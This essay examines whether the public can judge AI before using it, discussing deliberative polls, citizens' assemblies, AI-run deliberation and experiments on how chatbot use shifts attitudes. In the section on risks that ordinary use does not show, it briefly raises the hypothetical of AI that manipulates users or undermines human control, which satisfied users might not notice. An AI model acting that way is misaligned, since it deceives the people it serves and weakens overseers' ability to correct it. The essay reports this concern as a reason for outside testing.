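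Croy found a weakness in Collingridge's advice to make decisions easy to correct. Doing so costs money, and if nobody can foresee a technology's effects, nobody can tell how much is worth spending. The council could keep four people at the desk in case the chatbot disappoints, but if it turns out well, their wages will seem wasted. Croy also thought people can usually foresee some of a technology's effects. It was much easier to forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908, and some effects of chatbots can be forecast too. OpenAI had already worried about several of them when it held back GPT-2 in 2019.

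The second half of the dilemma is a matter of degree too. A technology can be popular without being entrenched, and many people who use a chatbot every day could stop tomorrow with little trouble. If Altman is right that most companies have changed how they work more slowly than he expected, many of them could still go back. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think his dilemma was insurmountable. The dilemma seems to me a better argument for keeping alternatives available, such as handwritten exams and a few people at the enquiry desk, than for keeping chatbots from the public.

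### Systems the public cannot use

Even where people can still go back, they may be judging older systems than the ones developers already have. On 1 August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had used an internal version of its next major model, Astra, on ten problems in mathematics and computer science that had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the model resolved or made substantial progress on the problems, and the public got Astra about five weeks later.

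On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from a newer "internal frontier model". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that there were 722 manuscripts, nearly all of them each from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The same unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem the month before. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly.

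A group of mathematicians who advise AI companies warned in September about "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". They asked the companies to stop testing hard problems on private models and to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

The delay before the public catches up varies. An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the company did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics "for several months", according to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Willison quotes a commenter on the same result who said that people at leading AI companies usually know what the best systems can do "months before anyone else".

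A five-week delay matters little when people are asked whether a chatbot should be blunter or whether pupils should use it for homework, because those questions concern the chatbot they already have. It matters more when they are asked how fast AI should be developed, because a company deciding whether to build its next system knows what its current one can do, while voters are still getting used to an older one.

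Releasing the model closes only part of this gap, because most people will never use it to its full extent. The October results took ChatGPT Pro an average of about three hours of thinking each. Willison also mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 having its model Mythos Preview look for weaknesses in cryptography.

### Risks that ordinary use does not show

Some harms are too rare for most users to notice. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A person who has 1,000 conversations with it has about a 0.1% chance of seeing this, so almost everyone will sincerely report that the chatbot is safe. But if the service handles a billion conversations a week, it gives dangerous advice about 1,000 times a week. The company might find these cases in its records, but the public can't find them by using the product.

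Other risks are collective or slow. A person can check whether a chatbot's summary is accurate, but not whether a million such summaries are making newspapers unprofitable. Van de Poel points out that people have run nuclear plants for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing the waste, which must stay safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, people could become very familiar with chatbots and still know little about how learning to write with them affects a generation.

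Satisfied users are also badly placed to detect some risks. OpenAI worries about AI that influences people to do things they otherwise would not, or that undermines human control. Users might well enjoy talking to a system that was good at influencing them. OpenAI accepts that it can't observe some dangerous behaviour in the real world, and says it looks for ways to study such behaviour in secure environments with restricted capabilities. The public can learn from these tests only if someone publishes the results.

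### Whether holding AI back would leave people more choice

Defenders of release can reply that a company also chooses for everyone when it keeps a model to itself. The company can use the model for its own research, while outsiders can't benefit from it or find its faults. The mathematicians' complaint supports this reply, since they objected to models that the companies had kept private.

United Nations University argues that AI companies moved too fast but concedes that they could not realistically have restricted generative AI to institutions. Models with public weights would have reached people anyway, less cautious competitors would have taken the market, and disabled people would have gone without useful accessibility tools. The university would have preferred a phased release, starting with lower-risk uses while schools and regulators prepared.

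None of this addresses the objection of critics who want someone other than the company to decide, because OpenAI still chooses whether to release or withhold a model. OpenAI writes that societies will have to find ways of "democratically deciding about these trade-offs", but it has released its models without waiting for them to do so.

Another reply is that public reaction can still reverse a decision after release. During the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to predict the grades of pupils who could not sit their exams, then dropped it after widespread criticism. Conditions for a reversal were unusually good, because every pupil could see the result, a single government was responsible, and it could fall back on teachers' assessments. The government applied the algorithm to pupils who never operated it themselves, which suggests that people can judge an AI system by what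 it does to them without having access to it.

Toronto's case is harder to reconcile with the argument that people must use AI first. In 2017, the city announced a plan with a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to build a "smart city" district. A network of sensors would collect data, and AI would help manage energy, parking and waste. Activists, academics, journalists and residents objected to the surveillance, and the project ended after three years of argument. The opposition may not have been the only cause, since companies can also have commercial reasons for leaving. But residents formed their views from the plan, before anyone had lived in the district. They had a specific proposal and time to argue about it before construction, whereas the public had neither before ChatGPT's launch.

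Both cases concerned where AI should be used. Public reaction can also change how a product behaves, as when OpenAI brought back its model GPT-4o after users protested. But none of these protests slowed the development of more capable AI. Successful protests are easier to find than failed ones, so a few reversals can't show how often protests succeed. A reversal can also come too late for the people already harmed. In the Netherlands, officials using a biased algorithm to detect benefit fraud wrongly accused thousands of families, and the outcry led the government to resign in 2021.

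## The case for asking an informed random sample

The opponents of Toronto's smart district had a plan to read and time to argue about it. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks ordinary people can judge difficult public questions if they have information and time to discuss it, and that a few hundred people picked at random can show what everyone else would think under the same conditions. He devised the deliberative poll for this purpose in 1988. In *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

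His colleague Alice Siu makes the same case for AI in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). She objects that a few people inside each company decide how AI may behave, and that the public often learns of their decisions only from investigative journalists. She wants informed members of the public to help write the rules before problems emerge. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, adds in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that companies are already deploying AI agents while people debate how much autonomy to give them, and "decisions are de facto being made". Fishkin and Siu's approach offers critics who want informed consent before release a way to inform at least a sample of the public.

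### Why most people stay uninformed

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs argued that it is rational for most voters to know little about politics, an idea he called rational ignorance. Fishkin (2006) builds on this idea in *Strategies of Public Consultation*. Suppose a better AI law would be worth £1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Ten hours of reading would earn her, on average, at most a hundredth of a penny. Altman described something similar when he said that people are too busy to listen to technologists speculate.

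Someone who compares two chatbots gets the one she picks, so public deployment gives people a good reason to learn how chatbots behave. It gives them much less reason to study how fast companies should develop AI, because one person's opinion on that question still has almost no effect on the outcome.

An ordinary poll can represent the whole population, but it doesn't reduce rational ignorance. Many respondents have barely thought about the question but answer it anyway. Fishkin recounts that when researchers asked Americans about the fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975", large percentages gave an opinion. Twenty years later, The Washington Post asked about repealing it, telling half the sample that President Clinton wanted the repeal and the other half that the Republican Congress did, so respondents could only react to who supposedly supported it.

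The people who respond to open consultations care more and may know more than others, but they are rarely typical. When Time magazine invited votes for its person of the century, people in Turkey organised, and Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, was far ahead in every category, including greatest entertainer. McKinsey's *What the people think when they're really thinking* calls this "a kind of paradox of openness", because inviting everybody leaves most people out. A consultation on AI would have the same problem if illustrators or AI investors organised and nobody else noticed the consultation.

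### How a deliberative poll works

*Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes a procedure in which organisers interview a random sample of people and invite them to an event. Because the organisers choose whom to approach, a campaign can't fill the event with its supporters. They ask the first set of questions just before the invitation, so they can record people's opinions before the event could influence them and compare those who come with those who decline.

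Those who accept receive a briefing setting out the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue usually checks it for balance and accuracy, and the organisers publish it. The board has to look for omissions as well as errors. Fishkin's example is advertising for "clean coal", which truthfully says that clean coal is cleaner than dirty coal but leaves out gas and wind. Likewise, an AI company could truthfully write that its new model makes fewer mistakes than the last one, and a critic on the board could insist on adding that the new model can do more damage.

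In the weeks before the event, participants start following the news and talking to friends and family about the subject. But people mostly talk to others like themselves, so at the event, usually a weekend, the organisers assign them at random to groups of about fifteen. A trained moderator encourages quiet people, restrains talkative ones and makes sure that the group hears every major argument. The small numbers also weaken rational ignorance, because each participant has one voice in fifteen and one vote in a few hundred.

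The groups then write questions for a panel of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. This lets participants fill gaps in the briefing and keeps any single expert from settling the matter for them. The sessions can also be hard to sit through. The journalist James Traub watched an online deliberative poll on American democratic reform in 2023. In *Can We Deliberate, Please?*, he reports that a nurse who took part complained of wanting "teaching, not preaching" from an expert, and that Traub himself was asleep 40 minutes into the hour.

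At the end, participants answer the original questions again, in confidence. They don't have to agree, so they have less reason to go along with their group, and the answers of people who said nothing all weekend count as much as anyone's. Many deliberative polls also have a control group, a separate random sample that answers both questionnaires but does not deliberate. If an AI accident made headlines between the two questionnaires, opinion would probably shift in both groups, and the organisers would know not to credit the whole change to deliberation. But a control group cannot show which part of the weekend changed people's minds.

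Participants in deliberative polls often change their opinions. Before a 2003 poll on American foreign policy, participants tended to favour cutting foreign aid, and only 18% knew or guessed that it made up 1% or less of the federal budget. Afterwards 64% did, and a majority wanted to increase aid. Fishkin and Luskin report statistically significant net changes on more than half of the policy questions across their polls. The participants who ended up knowing the most accounted for a disproportionate share of the change, which suggests that people were learning and not just giving in to their group. Still, Fishkin has directed or advised every deliberative poll so far, so much of the evidence for the method comes from people with a stake in it.

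### What a citizens' assembly does differently

Citizens' assemblies involve fewer people than deliberative polls but give them much more time. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a study for the OECD, found that assemblies averaged 90 members and almost 19 days of meetings over 47 weeks, while deliberative polls averaged 226 participants and 1.6 days. The OECD's good-practice principles, in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, recommend at least four full days for informed recommendations, well above the average for deliberative polls.

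Members of an assembly hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and they can often ask for more witnesses if they think something is missing. They then weigh the options, draft recommendations and vote on them, usually deciding by majority. Many assemblies add a minority report. The public authority that commissioned the assembly is supposed to reply.

An assembly can therefore propose something that nobody put in a questionnaire. The job applicant who wanted chatbots to correct letters but not write them, provided the rule applied to everyone, could argue for that rule in an assembly, whereas in a deliberative poll she could support it only if the organisers had included it. But joint drafting pressures people to compromise, and a report with 80% support does not show how strongly each member holds a view or what changed it. Fishkin calls the citizens' assembly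 a "debilitated version" of his method, according to Traub. His poll seems better for a question with known options, such as whether AI agents should ask before spending money, but an assembly may be worth the extra months when nobody has yet framed the question well.

### Judging AI that nobody has used

Both methods can be used to ask people about things that do not exist yet, which is their main attraction for AI. Between 1996 and 1998, Fishkin and his colleagues ran eight deliberative polls in Texas on how to supply the state's electricity. The share of participants willing to pay at least a dollar more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The state then built a lot of wind power. In *Democracy When the People Are Thinking*, Fishkin (2019) also describes a South Korean poll on two half-built nuclear reactors. The government opposed nuclear power but left the decision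 to a sample of nearly 500 people. They voted 59.5% to 40.5% to finish the reactors, and the government complied.

People might be able to judge an AI agent from a description before a company releases it, as Texans did with power stations, but an AI system that does something new for its users is harder to imagine. Texans had used electricity all their lives, and their appliances would work the same way on wind power. They had to weigh costs, pollution and reliability, all of which experts could estimate, whereas experts have often been wrong about what AI would do. In the poll on foreign aid, a figure from the budget could correct a false belief, but nobody has a comparable figure for how AI companions will affect friendship.

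A briefing is also a description, and Altman claims that descriptions of ChatGPT would not have helped. People can misjudge what they have not experienced even when they have all the facts. Someone thinking of taking in a lodger might read a fair account of what it involves, question several landlords and still be wrong about whether she would like it. Discussion does not help much either, because fifteen people who have never had a lodger cannot tell one another what having one is like.

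How much a briefing matters depends on the question. For a question such as how frank a chatbot should be, an hour of use probably teaches people more than an hour of reading. But when the question is how fast companies should develop AI, regular users need a briefing as much as everyone else, because they do not learn about rare dangers, unreleased systems or what rival companies would do from using a chatbot.

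Organisers can also combine what participants learn from a briefing with what they know from experience. In 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and several technology companies ran the Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll on AI agents. The lab's announcement, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, says that participants are asked to reflect on their lived experience as well as the briefing. Some participants still have far more experience than others.

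A more thorough version would lend every participant the same AI agent for a month before the weekend. Lending it to a random half of them would be better still, because the organisers could compare the two halves before and after the discussion. If the people who had used the agent reached much the same conclusions as those who had only read about it, Altman's premise would look weak. If they differed, the comparison would show which questions people need experience to answer.

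Asking an informed random sample would require a company to give access to a few hundred people rather than a billion. This undermines the argument that companies must release AI because people need to use it. Participants would still depend on the briefing to learn about AI's effects on schools and the labour market. The company would also have to trust them with an unreleased system, which might be unwise for the most dangerous models.

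### Who frames the question, who attends and who is left out

Organisers choose the questions, so even a balanced briefing doesn't help a participant who wants to discuss something else. Publishing the briefing lets outsiders check it, and the OECD advises that a team at arm's length should run the process. These safeguards protect the answers from bias better than they protect the choice of questions. The companies behind the Industry-Wide Forum wanted public feedback on questions the industry was already considering, and the lab's announcement promised them better "product market fit". Companies with that aim have little reason to ask whether they should build agents at all. A legislature or a charity could commission a poll that asks this, and should probably let participants add their own questions.

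Attendance is a real problem, but a less serious one than it may seem. In the poll Traub watched, recruiters contacted 30,000 people. About 40% said they would consider taking part, and many of those later dropped out. Across earlier deliberative polls, Fishkin and Luskin found that the people who came were a little older, better educated and more interested in the subject than those who only gave an interview. But that comparison leaves out people who refused the interview too. Organisers can check the sample's age and education against the census, but the census does not record distrust of technology companies, which might well lead someone to decline an invitation to discuss AI.

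Confident people may also dominate the discussion. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, note that some scholars suspect deliberation benefits some demographic groups more than others, and that accurate information can influence groups to different degrees. Fishkin and Luskin looked for such differences and found that age, education and similar traits explained almost none of the change in people's views. They also tested whether discussion makes groups more extreme, and found that about half the groups moved that way and half did not. Moderators probably helped, so the result may not hold for a badly run event.

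The hardest objection to answer is that people outside the sample have not deliberated. Suppose 40% of the public favours slowing AI development, and 60% of a sample does after a weekend of deliberation. Fishkin infers that the public would favour slowing down if it could consider the matter under good conditions. But if a government acted on this, most people would still not favour the policy and would probably never have heard of the poll. Fishkin concedes that his method leaves the rest of the population "largely untouched". He thinks the result should serve as a recommendation, which others ought to take seriously because people like them reached it after hearing both sides. This is a reasonable basis for advising a government or a company, but a weaker one for a binding decision, unless elected politicians have agreed in advance to be bound by the result, as they did in South Korea.

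Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday called Deliberation Day, on which all voters could discuss the issues in small groups a week before an election. But *Deliberative Democracy and Political Ignorance* argues that even a substantial increase in knowledge would leave most voters with little understanding of the many things a modern government does. People in a random sample have an easier task when they study only one subject.

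Public deployment has a clear advantage in reach. It has given more than a billion people some experience of chatbots, however shallow, while most of what people learn in a deliberative poll stays with a few hundred participants and whoever reads the results.

### Cost, AI moderators and AI delegates

Face-to-face deliberation is expensive. Fishkin's teams have paid for travel, hotels and childcare, and once sent a researcher to milk a participant's cows. *Before the Assembly*, a guide from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, puts the cost of a small local one at about $26,000. A national assembly costs far more, but a large AI company could afford it.

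Time is the bigger difficulty. DemocracyNext allows at least two months to secure a commitment and design the assembly, then two more for the lottery, before anyone meets. Its essay *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* warns that governance "cannot lag years behind deployment", yet an assembly that takes the average 47 weeks could finish its advice on an AI model after the developer has replaced it. The delay matters less for questions that outlast any one model, such as whether AI should decide who receives welfare benefits.

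AI could make deliberation cheaper and faster. The poll Traub watched used Stanford's online platform, which lets thousands of people deliberate at once. Its automated moderator prompts quiet participants, limits speaking time and moves the discussion along. The nurse mistook its voice for Alice Siu's. When a participant who seemed drunk started swearing, the software asked the others whether to cut him off, and they voted to let him stay. But several people in the group stayed silent despite the prompts, and Traub couldn't tell whether some others had read the briefing.

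The risks grow when AI also summarises what people say. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that these tools tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. If 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, the summary may fold their concern into a general heading or drop it. Participants usually cannot check the summary, and private companies, including large AI developers, control most of the tools. In a consultation about AI, a company's model might summarise what the public thinks of that company. Deliberative polls largely avoid this problem because they count answers to a questionnaire. For consultations that rely on AI, the political theorist Hélène Landemore suggests in Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*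 that AI should provide a quick starting point for several years of deliberation between people.

An automated moderator saves the organisers time, but participants must still give up a weekend. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid this on their public website, Habermolt. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It can then join deliberations by itself, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose joint statements and rank other agents' proposals. The site combines the rankings to find the statement most acceptable to all the agents. Users can inspect and correct everything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to do so.

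By the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations, and the opinions looked suspiciously alike. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users interviewed may have been unusual, but the agents seem to have written partly what their underlying models tend to write about such subjects. Only eight of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked.

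Even a perfectly faithful delegate would not solve the problem Fishkin started with. His participants learn things, hear objections and sometimes change their minds, while a Habermolt user doesn't have to follow the deliberation at all. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated deliberation can change the views of the people it represents. If it can't, the site can show what its users already thought, or an AI model's prediction of what they would think, but not their considered preferences.

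## Experiments on whether using AI changes what people think of it

Altman's argument assumes that people learn what they want from AI by using it. But someone could use a chatbot every day without learning this, just as a Habermolt user can take part in a deliberation without learning anything. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tested the assumption, mostly with random assignment. Their results suggest that using a system readily changes what people think of it. It is much less clear that use changes what people think governments and companies should do with AI.

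### Working for an algorithm

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit, a professor there, and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University. In February 2023, they invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. Of these, 1,502 completed all three stages.

The workers first said whether they would support using an algorithm instead of a human official to make public decisions, such as who gets parole or where police should patrol. On the whole they opposed it. They then heard about two further jobs with the same employer, cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating comments for $3. The employer described the better-paid job as particularly suitable for competent people who could see the bigger picture. Three days later, the employer told each worker which job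 they had, and whether an algorithm or a staff member called Daniel or Danielle had made the decision. In fact, Margalit and Raviv had assigned the jobs at random, and both involved the same work. Four to seven days after the work, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the policy questions again.

Workers who read that an algorithm had assigned their job were less satisfied with it and put in less effort. Some of those the algorithm had turned down complained that it couldn't know them personally, though others said much the same about Daniel. But the algorithm had no measurable effect on workers' views about public policy, even straight after the job, whether it had given them the better job or the worse one. Most of these workers had noticed the algorithm, since 73% later remembered that it had assigned them.

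This is useful evidence about AI that people don't choose to use, such as the software an employer uses to sort applications. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the workers never operated an AI system or saw one do anything. Only 15% of them were familiar with ChatGPT, which had been public for less than three months. They also read about only one decision, with $2 at stake, and a person who is refused a visa or a mortgage by an algorithm might react differently.

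### Reading about AI

The job was also an experiment. Each worker read eight short comments and rated how positive or negative they were. Workers were randomly assigned to read about either the future of fashion or AI, and to see either seven favourable comments or seven unfavourable ones among the eight. The AI comments were based on a 2018 survey of experts. One favourable comment was that AI might judge more consistently than people, who get tired and emotional. An unfavourable one was that AI can discriminate by race even without information about race, by using related facts such as where a person lives.

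The comments still affected opinions days later. Workers who had read the favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read nothing about AI to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who had read the unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Opinions also shifted on using AI to allocate food stamps and decide where to put homeless shelters. They hardly changed on using it for parole and restraining orders, where support had been lowest to begin with.

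The favourable comments increased support among both sceptics and people who already liked the idea. The unfavourable ones made supporters less keen but had little effect on sceptics, perhaps because sceptics had already thought of the objections. Among workers who read the favourable comments, 26% found the one about AI's accuracy most persuasive, 21% chose the one about safer workplaces, and only 7% chose the one about humans being tired and emotional. About a quarter of those who read the unfavourable comments found the one about racial discrimination most persuasive. Neither set changed views on unrelated policies such as background checks for gun buyers, so the favourable comments hadn't increased support simply by putting people in a good mood.

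The favourable comments shifted support for algorithms in public policy only slightly, by an average of about 0.04 points on the researchers' scale. Working for an algorithm had no detectable effect. The largest estimate was 0.010 points, with a margin of error of about 0.015 either way. If working for an algorithm had changed opinions as much as the comments did, the experiment would probably have detected it.

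Altman said that explaining ChatGPT in advance would not have made much difference. In this experiment, a job of about eight minutes, most of it reading, changed some people's opinions on where the government should use AI, while an encounter with an algorithm did not. This supports briefing a random sample of people rather than waiting for everyone to try the technology. But nobody measured opinions more than about a week later, so the shift may have worn off within a month. Most of the workers had also heard little about AI in February 2023, and the same comments might have less effect now that people have had years of news about it. Margalit and Raviv expect people to become less open to such information if AI turns into a party-political issue.

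### Half an hour with ChatGPT

Other experiments are closer to what Altman has in mind, because the participants used a chatbot themselves. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, while the rest had none. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot, and they enjoyed it more. They also gained a more critical and realistic understanding of what the chatbot could do. They became less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and their hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same.

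The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect. If the two groups were the same size, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if at least about 65% of the chatbot users scored above the average non-user. So a short conversation probably doesn't change people's hopes for AI much, but it could still raise or lower them a little.

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) found wider effects with a larger sample. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age people in Britain with ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT and asked the other 537 not to. The whole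 survey typically took 28 minutes.

On average, using ChatGPT did not change how likely people thought they were to lose their jobs to technology, or to someone better at using it. Users became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI would benefit people like them and that its products did more good than harm. They also became 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it. The researchers had predicted that users would become more worried about their jobs and more negative about AI.

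Yet they also became clearly more supportive of government-funded training, slightly more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs, and more likely to place themselves on the political left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to do well themselves but worried about others who would not. The explanation is plausible, but they added it to their original predictions and didn't test it directly. There are also some odd differences that don't show up in the averages. Support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale among men and fell by about the same amount among women. With so many questions and subgroups, some of these results may be due to chance.

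Unlike the Mechanical Turk workers, these participants changed their minds about whether the government should limit some uses of AI, possibly because ChatGPT had just helped them, whereas the algorithm had only judged the workers. Timing alone can't explain the difference, because the algorithm had no effect on the workers' policy views even when Margalit and Raviv asked right after the job. But Haslberger and colleagues asked only once, within the same half hour, when the British participants still had the tasks in mind and may have guessed what the survey was about. We don't know how many would have given the same answers a week later.

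A smaller study, *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, found no general effect even straight after the conversation. Researchers told 55 people that they were about to chat with an AI counsellor. The participants' average score for positive attitudes towards AI was 3.50 before the chat and 3.48 after it, and their negative attitudes hardly changed.

### Newer systems and longer use

Someone who tried GPT-3.5 for a few minutes in 2023 had a very different experience from someone whose AI agent now does their shopping. Later experiments used better systems, and some lasted for weeks, but they mostly asked people how they wanted to use AI in their own lives.

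In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to describe a recent emotional experience to either an AI or another participant they didn't know, in a five-minute typed conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment (autumn 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second (spring 2026). Across both experiments, with 944 participants in the final analysis, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

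Most of the gap seems to come from people who found a stranger better company than they had feared, rather than from people who wanted more of AI after five minutes with one. The researchers had asked everyone beforehand whom they would rather talk to. In the group that then talked to an AI, 67.7% had already preferred AI, and that share rose by only about two points. In the group that talked to a stranger, the preference for AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%, and people rated strangers as much less judgemental than before. The comparison is rough, because the earlier question was about the experience people had just recalled and the later one was about a future experience.

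Shi and colleagues also ran a longer trial with OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. At the beginning and end, 981 people said whether they would choose AI to talk to about personal issues, and whether they would choose a human.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
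|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who spent a month discussing impersonal topics with ChatGPT did not become more eager to confide in it. They had as much daily practice as the other participants, so the topic mattered more than familiarity. As in the study by Schmidt and colleagues, people seem to learn about the uses they actually try. If so, a billion people who use chatbots to write emails may know little about whether they would want AI to teach their children.

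The trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so only the comparison between topics shows cause and effect. The groups also differed noticeably at the start despite the random assignment, though the researchers adjusted for this. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled followed the instructions closely enough to be in the analysis, and anyone who disliked talking to a chatbot every day would have had good reason to drop out.

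In an experiment at a Singapore university in spring 2025, 52 people talked to GPT-4o as a friend for five days and kept a diary for another five, in random order. According to *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), they rated AI's empathy at 67.8 out of 100 after the week with the chatbot and 51.6 after the week with the diary. Their general attitudes to AI were almost identical in the two weeks, at 3.37 and 3.40 out of 5, and so was their trust in it. But this design can't easily detect lasting changes, because about half the participants used the chatbot first. Any lasting change in their attitudes would have carried over into their diary week and made the two weeks look alike.

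First impressions of AI may also fade with longer use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' trust more often rose after they first used an AI programming assistant, and more often fell after extended use. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of the AI assistant Copilot in a US state transport department. Employees found it less useful for their work than they had expected, but their trust in it barely changed. Some of the most enthusiastic employees became less enthusiastic, but any repeated survey would be expected to show some of this decline, because people with extreme scores tend to score nearer the average next time.

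Some studies found disappointment, but in *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, and felt closer to it. The difference presumably depends on how well a system suits the job and what people expected from it. But a half-hour experiment may record enthusiasm that would have disappeared within a couple of months.

One of the longest studies suggests that both positive and negative attitudes to AI can weaken over time. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their score for negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17, while they described themselves as more dependent on AI. There was no comparison group, so the changes may have had nothing to do with their own use. But if they did, people may become less excited and less worried about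 AI as it becomes part of their routine.

### Users who were already favourable

A Danish study shows that simply comparing users with non-users can mislead. *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,899 people in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and again in 2024. It asked whether AI in healthcare had more benefits than risks, more risks than benefits, or an equal amount of each, with "don't know" as a fourth option. By 2024, 1,195 of the respondents had used ChatGPT, but only 155 used it often.

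| | Users, 2022 → 2024 | Non-users, 2022 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly benefits | 61.5% → 55.7% | 35.1% → 29.3% |
| Equal | 16.9% → 19.9% | 18.7% → 19.0% |
| Mostly risks | 2.7% → 7.2% | 3.5% → 6.6% |
| Don't know | 18.9% → 17.2% | 42.7% → 45.1% |

In 2024, ChatGPT users were 26 percentage points more likely than non-users to see mostly benefits. But the difference was just as large in 2022, before any of them could have used it. The future users were younger, better educated and more often men, and they already viewed medical AI more favourably.

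Isaksen and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT reduced uncertainty and made undecided people more positive. Among people who answered "don't know" in 2022, 29% of users saw mostly benefits two years later, compared with 14% of non-users. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, users' odds of moving from "don't know" to "benefits", rather than staying undecided, were 3.2 times those of non-users. Users who started out favourable were also less likely to change their minds.

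But the share seeing mostly benefits fell by 5.8 points in both groups, so users did not become more favourable overall relative to non-users. Both findings can be true because many survey answers are a little random. Suppose two people tick "don't know", and one of them belongs to a group in which most people like medical AI. That person was probably leaning towards liking it, and would be more likely than the other to say so next time, even without using a chatbot. The adjustments would remove only part of this difference.

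There is better evidence that users are less likely to be unsure. The share of "don't know" answers fell by 1.7 points among users and rose by 2.4 points among non-users. Even this difference may not be due to ChatGPT, since people who try new technology may also read more about it, and the researchers didn't measure what people had seen in the news. The participants' average age was 65, and almost half had diabetes, so younger and healthier people may have reacted differently.

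More frequent surveys could help to separate the effect of using AI from everything else that happened in those two years. For *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025 about their use of AI, their knowledge of it and their attitudes towards it. They have finished collecting the data but are still analysing it. Because the surveys were two months apart, the researchers should be able to see whether people's attitudes change before or after they start using AI.

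### Why experience may stay out of politics

An algorithm could annoy people enough to affect their work but not their views on algorithms in government. This seems odd, but political scientists have found something similar with unemployment. People who lose their jobs often treat it as a private misfortune and don't blame the government. *Contextualizing Personal Experience* (Mutz, 1994) calls this a tendency to "morselize" experience, or keep each experience separate instead of treating it as evidence about the country.

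Mutz compared a national survey with news coverage towards the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Among people who had seen a lot of news about unemployment, their own experience of it had a stronger effect on how they rated Reagan. Heavy coverage also made them more likely to judge national unemployment by what had happened to them. People seem to have learned from the news that their problem was common and that a president might be partly responsible for it.

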